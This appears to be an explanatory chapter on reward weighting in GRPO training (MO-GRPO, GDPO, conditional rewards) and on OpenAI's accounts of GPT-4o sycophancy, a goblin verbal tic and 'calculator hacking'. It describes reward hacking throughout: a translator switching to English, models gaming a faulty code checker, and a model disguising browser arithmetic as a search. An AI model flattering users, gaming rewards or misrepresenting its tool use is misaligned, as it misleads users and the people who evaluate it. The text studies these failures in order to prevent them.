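In Han's first experiments, raising the safety multiplier did not change the updates, because GRPO's division cancelled it. A term's nominal weight is its coefficient in the reward formula, and its effective weight is its actual influence on the updates. The two can also differ when every coefficient is 1. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the plain sum of two scores as the reward. BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, scored accuracy, and jReadability scored how easy the Japanese was to read.

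Under GRPO, the Llama-based model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. Given a sentence about technology and working from home, it replied in English that "our lives have changed a lot because of technology". The reply scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A Japanese translation from a model trained with the researchers' fix scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

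With equal weights, the English reply scores 1.56 in total and the translation 1.09. Failing to translate lowers the accuracy score by only 0.12, while the simple English raises the readability score by 0.59. The translation would score higher than the English reply only if the readability weight were below about 0.2.

The table gives accuracy, readability and the share of comparisons in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's. Dr. GRPO is a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, and MO-GRPO is the fix.

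| Training | Sarashina | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66, 0.70, 50% | 0.67, 0.66, 50% | 0.65, 0.67, 50% |
| GRPO | 0.62, 0.86, 66.0% | 0.65, 0.74, 53.0% | 0.60, 0.90, 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.67, 0.73, 68.4% | 0.67, 0.66, 69.6% | 0.63, 0.77, 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.69, 0.76, 76.8% | 0.67, 0.67, 88.8% | 0.66, 0.69, 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy on all three models. The judge still preferred the trained model to the untrained one for Sarashina and, narrowly, for Qwen. Llama was the only model that ended up worse than it started, so by that standard it is the only clear case of reward hacking.

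### How the spread sets the effective weight

GRPO's advantages depend on how rewards differ among the outputs in a group. A reward term that gives every output nearly the same score adds little to those differences, however important its designers think it is.

Take two independent rewards, R_1 and R_2, with equal weights and standard deviations σ_1 and σ_2. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total has the standard deviation σ = √(σ_1² + σ_2²), and the advantage is

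A = (R_1 + R_2 − mean) / σ.

The covariance of R_1 with A is σ_1²/σ, because R_2 is independent of R_1 and contributes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviations of R_1 and A, which are σ_1 and 1, gives

corr(R_1, A) = σ_1 / σ.

Ichihara and colleagues illustrate this with two rewards whose spreads are 1 and 5. Then σ is √26, or about 5.10, so their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The second reward almost entirely determines the advantage, although both nominal weights are 1. With unequal weights, each σ_i becomes w_iσ_i, so nominal weight times spread is a reasonable measure of effective weight.

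On literary texts, the accuracy scores for Llama's translations had a standard deviation of 0.065, and the readability scores had one of 0.204. If the two scores were independent, accuracy would have a correlation of 0.30 with the advantage, and readability 0.95. These standard deviations are across different texts, whereas GRPO compares translations of the same text. However, readability also varied more than accuracy during GRPO training on Sarashina.

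This explains why accuracy improved little, but not why it fell. For that, the two rewards must pull against each other. If their covariance is c, the correlation becomes

corr(R_1, A) = (σ_1² + c) / (σσ_1),

which is negative when c is below −σ_1². With spreads of 1 and 5, this happens once the correlation between the rewards is below −0.2. At −0.3, the first reward has a correlation of −0.10 with the advantage, so training tends to lower it even though the formula rewards it. Ichihara and colleagues did find a negative correlation between accuracy and readability, though they tracked it while training with their repair.

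GRPO divides by the spread of the total reward, but this does not create the imbalance, because it scales both rewards alike. Dr. GRPO omits the division and has the same correlations. It probably did better in Japanese because its KL penalty was stronger relative to the reward. The total reward varied by only about 0.2, so GRPO's division made the reward's part of the update about five times larger relative to the penalty. In a second experiment, on translation into Chinese, the readability score usually varied by 1 or more, so the division could not enlarge the updates in this way. Dr. GRPO did no better than GRPO on Llama in that experiment. The judge preferred the Dr. GRPO model to the untrained model in only 28.3% of comparisons, and the GRPO model in only 33.2%.

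### Putting each reward on its own scale

Like the constrained method of Girgis and colleagues, MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately before adding them:

A_i = Σ_k (r_ik − mean_k) / std_k,

where r_ik is the score of output i on reward k. Two independent rewards then each have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the total advantage, whatever their original spreads. If the rewards have a correlation of ρ with each other, both figures become √((1 + ρ)/2), which stays positive unless the rewards are exact opposites.

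Suppose a group contains seven copies of the Japanese translation described above and one copy of the English reply. GRPO gives the English reply an advantage of +2.65 because its total reward is higher. With separate normalisation, the English reply gets +2.65 for readability and −2.65 for accuracy. These add up to 0, so the repair removes the incentive to answer in English without discouraging it.

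In the Chinese experiment, 14.7% of the untrained Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. Training with GRPO raised this share to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a large penalty for text that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese. With this penalty, the reward no longer favoured the wrong language, and GRPO produced only 1.2% non-Chinese outputs. The judge preferred it to the untrained model in 71.5% of comparisons, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

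A third remedy was to estimate each reward's mean and spread once, on older data, and keep them fixed. This amounts to choosing better nominal weights, and it also prevented the hacking. The important change was therefore to the relative scale of the rewards, and recalculating that scale for every group added only a little.

MO-GRPO did best with the judge on every model. For Qwen, the judge preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time although its accuracy and readability had hardly changed, so the judge must have responded to something that neither score measures. The experiments had no human judges. The problem did not appear on every model, since GRPO improved readability with the larger Qwen2.5-7B without any loss of accuracy.

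### Different rewards, the same advantage

In January 2026, researchers at NVIDIA proposed nearly the same fix for a different reason in *GDPO*. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward separately, adds the results and then normalises the sum across the whole batch of prompts. The last step keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards.

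*GDPO* gives an example with two outputs and two rewards, each 0 or 1. In one group the outputs' total rewards are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups (the example uses the sample standard deviation, which is larger than the one in the first section). The updates are therefore the same size, even though one output in the second group satisfies both rewards and the other satisfies neither. Normalising each reward separately still gives ±0.71 in the first group but gives ±1.41 in the second.

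Normalising each reward separately recovers some of the lost information but not all of it. Suppose three outputs all have a total of 1, the first two from reward 1 and the third from reward 2. GRPO gives them all an advantage of 0. Separate normalisation does too, contrary to the claim in *GDPO*. The scores are (1, 1, 0) for reward 1 and (0, 0, 1) for reward 2, so the normalised lists are exact opposites and add up to 0. Only unequal weights would separate these outputs, and they would do so under GRPO too.

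The experiments compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task:

- **Tool use:** The rewards were for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% and 76.3% of outputs had the correct format. Leaving out GRPO's division gave 29.3% accuracy but no correctly formatted outputs at all.
- **Mathematics:** The rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons across three models and five benchmarks, tied in one and less accurate in four. It exceeded the token limit less often in all 15.
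- **Code:** With rewards for passing tests and for brevity, GDPO raised the pass rate on four benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points over GRPO. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

On AIME, the hardest mathematics benchmark, GDPO beat GRPO on all three models, but both methods left the models less accurate than before training. The accuracy of the largest DeepSeek model, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 55.4% to 53.1% with GDPO and to 50.2% with GRPO. The models had learned to keep within the token limit but lost some accuracy in doing so.

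### Why lower weights did not protect correctness

*GDPO* reports a test of what a designer would normally do to favour correctness over brevity, which is to lower the weight on brevity. The test used the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with the correctness weight fixed at 1. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. Responses became clearly longer only at a weight of 0.25.

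Prompts where every attempt is wrong are part of the reason. On these prompts, GRPO's division cancels the length weight w, as with the length penalties described earlier. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so if only one of four wrong attempts is short, it gets an advantage of 1.73w before the batch step, instead of the 1.73 it gets under GRPO. This advantage is smaller, but nothing opposes the push towards short answers, because correctness gives all four attempts 0.

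The alternative is a conditional reward, which counts only if another reward has reached a threshold. Here a response earned the length reward only if it was correct. A wrong answer then earns 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 1 + w, so a group of wrong answers no longer produces an update.

The table gives accuracy on AIME and the share of responses over 4,000 tokens. Before training, these were 55.4% and 85.6%.

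| Length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| For any short response | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Only for short correct responses | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |

The conditional reward raised accuracy with both algorithms, and with GDPO the model became more accurate than before training, though responses exceeded the limit more often. Lowering w now made overlong responses steadily more common, as expected. But the benefit depended on the algorithm. With GRPO, the conditional reward lowered accuracy on three of the other four benchmarks and left it unchanged on the fourth.

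As with the bonus for critiques, the policy with the highest total reward has at least 1/(1 + w) of the highest possible accuracy. This minimum is half at w = 1 and 80% at w = 0.25.

### A test with easier rewards

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested these repairs in a harder setting. They trained models to solve mathematics problems and added a second reward that was much easier to earn. In one version, this reward went to responses of fewer than 200 tokens. In the other, which imitated a faulty checker, it went to any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. Their conditional rule, TAG, gives 0.5 for a correct answer, or 1 if the answer also earns the easy reward. This is the same as the conditional rule above, apart from a factor of 2.

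The table gives the share of unseen problems that the models solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, short | Qwen3-1.7B, negative | Qwen3-4B, short | Qwen3-4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| TAG | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

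Normalising the rewards separately worked no better than simply adding them. With both methods, the models trained for brevity wrote nine-token guesses, and those trained with the faulty checker made nearly every answer negative. With TAG, responses were 33% and 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone, but the share of problems solved fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short failed, with scores of 14.2% and 21.9%, so the harder reward must count by itself.

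Li and colleagues also varied the weight of the negative-answer reward between 0.1 and 0.5 on the smaller model. A lower weight delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and an average correctness of 0.02 to 0.03. Training on correctness alone gave an average of 0.31.

With a bonus weight of 0.1, the collapsed model's total reward was at most about 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.13. The model trained on correctness alone would have scored at least 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.28 on the same formula, so the run ended far below the best available total. The bound in the first section allows a small loss for policies near the best total, but GRPO's updates do not simply follow that total. When every answer in a group is wrong, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a small bonus affect the update as much as a large one would.

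Verma reached a similar conclusion about the search agent. None of four variants with separate normalisation beat the reward that made the added terms depend on correctness. The evidence is weak because one variant was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory.

Designers of a conditional reward must also decide which reward comes first. Format is not always easier to learn than correctness, though that is the usual guess. In a tool-use run in *SAW* (2026), correctness levelled off quickly while format was still changing. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone and giving priority to the one that changes the model least. This method chose correctness in all their tests, but they acknowledge that a reward can change the model very little and still be the wrong goal.

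### Equal influence is a choice of weights

Developers have adopted GDPO quickly. *AesCode* (2026) uses it to combine seven rewards for code that reproduces an image, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it essential when rewards have very different scales or variances. But dividing by the spread also sets weights, and designers may not want every reward to have equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues make this point, giving safety and style as an example of goals with different priorities.

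Giving conflicting rewards equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged. The researchers trained models on instructions with one reward that favoured long responses and another that favoured the length of a reference answer. After training with MO-GRPO, Llama scored 5.28 on the first reward, up from 5.26, and 0.42 on the second. The researchers consider this the right outcome for two conflicting goals, but a developer might disagree after paying for training that barely changed the model.

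Another difficulty arises when almost all attempts satisfy a reward. Suppose eight of 16 attempts are correct and 15 have the right format, and the one with the wrong format is correct.

| Attempt | GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| Correct, wrong format | −0.88 | −2.87 |
| Wrong, right format | −0.88 | −0.74 |

GRPO gives the correct answer that has a format error the same score as the wrong answers. Normalising the reward terms separately favours the wrong answers, because only one answer has a format error, which puts its format score far from the mean.

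*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by multiplying each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's current average as a fraction of its range and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. If the 16 attempts are typical of the batch and γ is 1, format gets a weight of 1/16 and correctness 1/2. The correct answer with a format error then gets +0.26 and the wrong answers −0.48, before the final normalisation. In mathematics, this method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each configuration was trained only once. The method can fail when a reward cannot reach its nominal maximum, because it keeps a high weight on that reward even when there is no room left to improve. *GD²PO* (2026) instead discards responses on which the separate advantages conflict too strongly.

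Rewards that hardly vary are a problem even without such conflicts, because normalising them can amplify noise. If four responses have format scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 1, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, although the difference of 0.01 may be only measurement noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's update, measured as squared error, is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum. The same arithmetic applies to each reward that a method normalises separately.

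*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on a small constant in the divisor for stability when a reward is nearly the same for every response. This helps only if the constant is large enough compared with the reward's standard deviation. MO-GRPO's sample code adds 0.0001, while the standard deviation in the example is 0.0043, so the constant would shrink the advantage by only about 2%.

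*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite advice, which is to put more weight on rewards that vary more. It multiplies each reward's normalised advantage by that reward's nominal weight and spread, adds the results, and divides by the weighted sum of the spreads. Multiplying by the spread undoes the normalisation, so the numerator is the same as in plain GRPO. Only the divisor differs, which makes the updates smaller when the rewards disagree. The balance between the rewards within a group is unchanged, so this method would still have favoured the English reply.

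The table shows average accuracy in their experiments, which used a length limit for mathematics and a format reward for tool use. The third row is GDPO without its batch step.

| Training | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Tool use, 3B | Tool use, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 47.8% |
| Sum of rewards | 39.0% | 46.3% | 51.0% | 58.4% |
| Separate normalisation | 38.8% | 45.4% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
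| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% | 52.7% | 60.1% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% | 56.7% | 63.0% |

In mathematics, models trained with GDPO scored far below the untrained models, though nearly all their responses stayed within the limit. The batch step appears to be the cause, since the version without it did well. But on tool use with the 7-billion-parameter model, the version without the batch step did worse than the untrained model, and *GDPO* reports that removing the step sometimes prevents convergence. The published results do not show when the step helps.

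The two recommendations assume different things about what a large spread means. Ichihara and colleagues also tested their method on a simple choice among 50 actions, using rewards with random noise that had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The reward that varied most was mostly noise, so reducing its influence helped. Jiang and colleagues treat a large spread as a sign of a strong learning signal, which is plausible when a program checks the answers and some attempts succeed while others fail. Designers cannot tell these cases apart from the spread alone, so they need to know why a reward varies before deciding how much influence to give it.

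## Added reward signals in ChatGPT: user ratings, a playful style and web searches

Ichihara and colleagues knew both rewards and could retrain their translator with one change, so they could work out why it had stopped translating. Outsiders cannot do this for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Its users have encountered three unwanted habits. One version flattered them, several kept mentioning goblins, and some used a web browser to do sums while behaving as if they had searched. OpenAI has written about all three without giving reward formulas or weights. Its accounts combine measurements of what the models wrote with inferences about what the training rewarded.

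### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of honest or useful answers. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a milder example. When a user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

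Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

On April 29, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account on May 2. The company trains its models on many reward signals, which rate whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, among other things. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model towards flattery. The company believed that the combined changes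 had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A sum of rewards can produce this result. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and three changes each shift the total by 0.08 in favour of flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.12 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.04 after all three. Testing each change separately would reveal no problem, and OpenAI does test many adjustments independently before combining them. The primary signal can also lose influence while its coefficient stays the same, because its effective weight depends partly on how much the other terms vary.

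The evidence that this happened is weak. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with a model trained without the rating signal. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally does. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion internally, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This supports the ratings explanation, but they report no measurements to back up the conclusion.

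The version that OpenAI restored makes the cause of the sycophancy less clear. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, employees called the April update HH and the late-March version that replaced it GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the rating signal was new in April, something else must have made GG sycophantic. But OpenAI's April post describes user ratings as an established part of its training, so GG may have been trained on them in some other way.

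The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases are weak evidence about the effects of the new signal, because they were spread over the spring and summer and HH was in use for only a few days.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that informed the launch decision measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the new model liked it. Four employees told the newspaper that people preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

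An A/B test of this kind is a poor check on a model trained to earn approval. It uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Flattering and useful models can both do well on all of these. Tarek and Beheshti's violation rates had a similar weakness, because the same detectors set the penalties and measured the outcome.

The way OpenAI chose HH may have made the flattery worse. Engineers had created many versions of the update, kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Picking the version that users like most favours flattery even if the training reward doesn't include user ratings.

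Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the newspaper that the team had found HH off, and three employees said that the team had created a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, good results from users outweighed the testers' doubts when OpenAI made its decision.

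OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. In training, it promised to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The added weight could help if people tire of flattery, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval.

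### Goblins

OpenAI also promised to let users choose from several default personalities. It later offered one called Nerdy, whose system prompt told the model to be playful, undercut pretension and enjoy the strangeness of the world. A reward signal encouraged this style during reinforcement learning. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces an odd habit to that signal.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, mentions of the creatures became even more common, and the company looked for a cause.

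The Nerdy style accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in ChatGPT's other responses. This difference alone does not show that the reward was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playful language could increase the mentions without any special training.

The responses from training provide better evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward scored the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference, but the smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the creature responses scoring higher in 16. If the datasets were independent and either kind of response was equally likely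 to score higher, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although OpenAI picked out this reward because it stood out.

The comparison does not show whether mentioning the creatures in itself raised the reward, because responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the response again could show which explanation is right, but OpenAI reports no such test. Training would have a similar effect either way. If the highest-scoring responses mention goblins more often, making those responses more likely also makes mentions of goblins more likely, whether or not the model is aiming for a high reward.

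This is stronger evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, because here OpenAI examined the scores from one signal. But it did not publish a training run that was identical except for leaving out that signal.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but the same parameters produce responses with and without the prompt, and a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI tracked both groups during training and found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 2% to 6%, a rate of 0.02% without it would have risen to nearly 0.06%.

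Later training can strengthen such a habit. Developers often reuse a model's own responses in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. If a reward has made goblins more common in those responses, a model trained on them will mention goblins more readily. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

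OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature mentions then dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. The company also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data with creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. Retiring the Nerdy prompt was clearly not enough to end the habit, but it is unclear whether the reward or the fine-tuning data kept it going, since both were probably still in use when GPT-5.5 began training.

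The goblins also prompted an outside experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers containing the word "goblin", always under the same system prompt, then measured how often the word appeared under that prompt and others. The models learned from examples instead of rewards, so the experiment tests how the habit spreads, not how it begins. The table gives the share of responses containing "goblin" after training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

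| Model and training | Same prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty is the forward KL described earlier, applied only to responses written without a system prompt. It keeps those responses close to the starting model's while still allowing the model to learn to mention goblins under the training prompt. It also reduced mentions of goblins under prompts to which it was never applied.

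How far a habit spread depended on the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained models on four habits under 15 prompts each, and measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with having no system prompt. The greater the change, the more the habit stayed confined to the prompt used in training, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The goblin habit stayed largely confined when trained under a prompt for a playful mentor, where its rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts. One might therefore have expected a distinctive prompt such as Nerdy to limit the spread more than it did at OpenAI.

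Earlier training may explain part of the difference. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained it to do so again under other prompts, the average gap between the training prompt and the rest shrank from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Some of this was inevitable, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins elsewhere. But that stage also reduced the gap for sycophancy, which the model learned afterwards, from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Putting goblins into general fine-tuning data, as OpenAI did by accident, could therefore make later habits spread more easily, though nobody has tested this on a model of ChatGPT's size.

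Zhao and colleagues also observed the spread with reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty checker. The checker gave full reward to any program that defined its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. The model used this trick to pass off a wrong solution in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade the trick.

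Zhao and colleagues found that a KL penalty on responses without a system prompt cut the trick to at most 0.2% under all four prompts they tested. The ordinary KL penalty, which applies under the training prompt, also eliminated it, but with that penalty the model solved 3.1 to 5.3 percentage points fewer problems. They suggest that their penalty makes the model less likely to try the trick, which gives training fewer chances to reward it. The results come from one small model with one flaw in its checker, and accuracy varied by several points between runs.

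### Sums presented as searches

GPT-5.1 also showed a new behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Using the tool for arithmetic is harmless, but presenting this as a search could lead a user to think that the answer came from a source.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this as reward hacking, which implies that the behaviour earned reward in training, but the paper does not describe the reward. One plausible fault is a bonus for any use of the browser, whatever the purpose. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and using the browser adds 0.05. A direct answer to a simple question then earns 1, and the same answer with a needless sum in the browser earns 1.05. When every answer is correct, even a much smaller bonus would have the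 same effect under GRPO, because it divides by the spread of the rewards, but OpenAI has not said whether its algorithm does this.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, lists the habit as a deceptive behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests that the habit may also have let the model earn credit for using the web without citing a source, because a real search returns pages that the model should cite, while a sum returns only a number.

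In Mule and colleagues' experiment, a model likewise earned its format points with an empty reasoning section. Both behaviours look like useful work, but an empty section is easy to see, while a ChatGPT user may not know what the model typed into the browser.

### Forecasting how often it would happen

The frequency of calculator hacking is better documented than its cause. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they and other OpenAI researchers try to predict misbehaviour before a launch:

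1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. Another model searches the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds.
4. After the launch, the researchers make the same counts on real conversations and compare.

Among the models studied, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour. In GPT-5.2 it occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking can account for only a small part of that 1.6%, which also covers invented facts, false claims about tools and overconfident answers. These figures do not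 show which change in training caused the overall fall in deception.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked. The simulation had pointed to a large fall from GPT-5.2, but the habit became 3.2 times as common, so assuming no change would have given a much smaller error.

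To find the source of such errors, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the users' messages came from the right period, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. Williams and colleagues suspect that their software for generating responses differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed theirs. A habit that depends on a browser is especially easy to misjudge if the simulated browser behaves differently from the real one.

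The paper gives more exact timing for the GPT-5.4 predictions, which the post calls pre-registered. The researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, the day after the system card's publication date. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the model's release but before they had looked at the results. The figure of 1.7 comes from these later forecasts. Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts scored no better on average than assuming no change, though they usually did better where a rate changed by at least half.

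Finding a new behaviour may be easier than predicting how often it will occur. After GPT-5.1 launched, the researchers simulated the launch, and their automated search picked out calculator hacking. OpenAI could therefore have used the search to find the behaviour in advance. The researchers call this limited evidence because it concerns one behaviour that was fairly common.

The list of tracked behaviours now includes encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional beliefs, which resemble the problems with the April 2025 update. The forecast rate of encouraging emotional reliance for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 32.1. OpenAI now measures these behaviours before a launch, which it did not do for HH, but an estimate that is only a third of the actual rate could still make a model look safer than it is.

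### Matching the repair to the fault

If OpenAI's diagnosis of GPT-4o is right, giving user ratings less weight could have prevented the flattery. The ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI could also have counted a thumbs-up only when the answer also scored well on the primary signal, like the length rewards that count only for correct answers.

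A smaller weight would have done less about the goblins. When two responses under the Nerdy prompt are otherwise equally good, the style reward decides between them at any weight, so lowering the weight may only slow the habit's growth. The designers need to change what the style reward measures, which is difficult when it scores one response at a time. OpenAI observes that a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming. The problem is the repetition of the same joke across thousands of conversations, which can't be detected from any one of them. A history-based penalty for overused words could detect it, though it would need to exempt words that are common for good reason, such as "frog".

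If the reward did count any use of the browser, lowering the weight would not have helped much either, because the model can do a needless sum in the browser with almost no effort. The designers would have to reward a search only when the model had opened a relevant page and used it in the answer. That check is harder to automate than counting browser calls, and a model could exploit its errors too, for instance by citing a page that does not support the claim.

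## When an added term changes the best policy, and whether the model pursues it

If OpenAI's training did reward any use of the browser, doing a needless sum there would have scored higher than answering directly. We can work out mathematically which added terms can reverse a ranking in this way, but it takes experiments to find out what the trained model is doing when it earns the reward. The model may have picked up a habit that happened to score well, or it may work out what its graders reward and do that.

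### Why almost any term can conflict with the task

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for agents that can act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same score (see the first section).

An example shows why randomness matters. A coding agent's total reward is its solve rate minus a penalty for long answers.

| Policy | Solve rate | Penalty | Total |
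|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solve half the tasks, at length | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Solve every task, briefly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pick the brief policy 35% of the time, otherwise do nothing | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

The first three policies rank in the same order by solve rate and by total. The fourth, which makes a random choice at the start of each episode, solves fewer tasks than the long-winded policy but has a higher total, so the two rewards are hackable.

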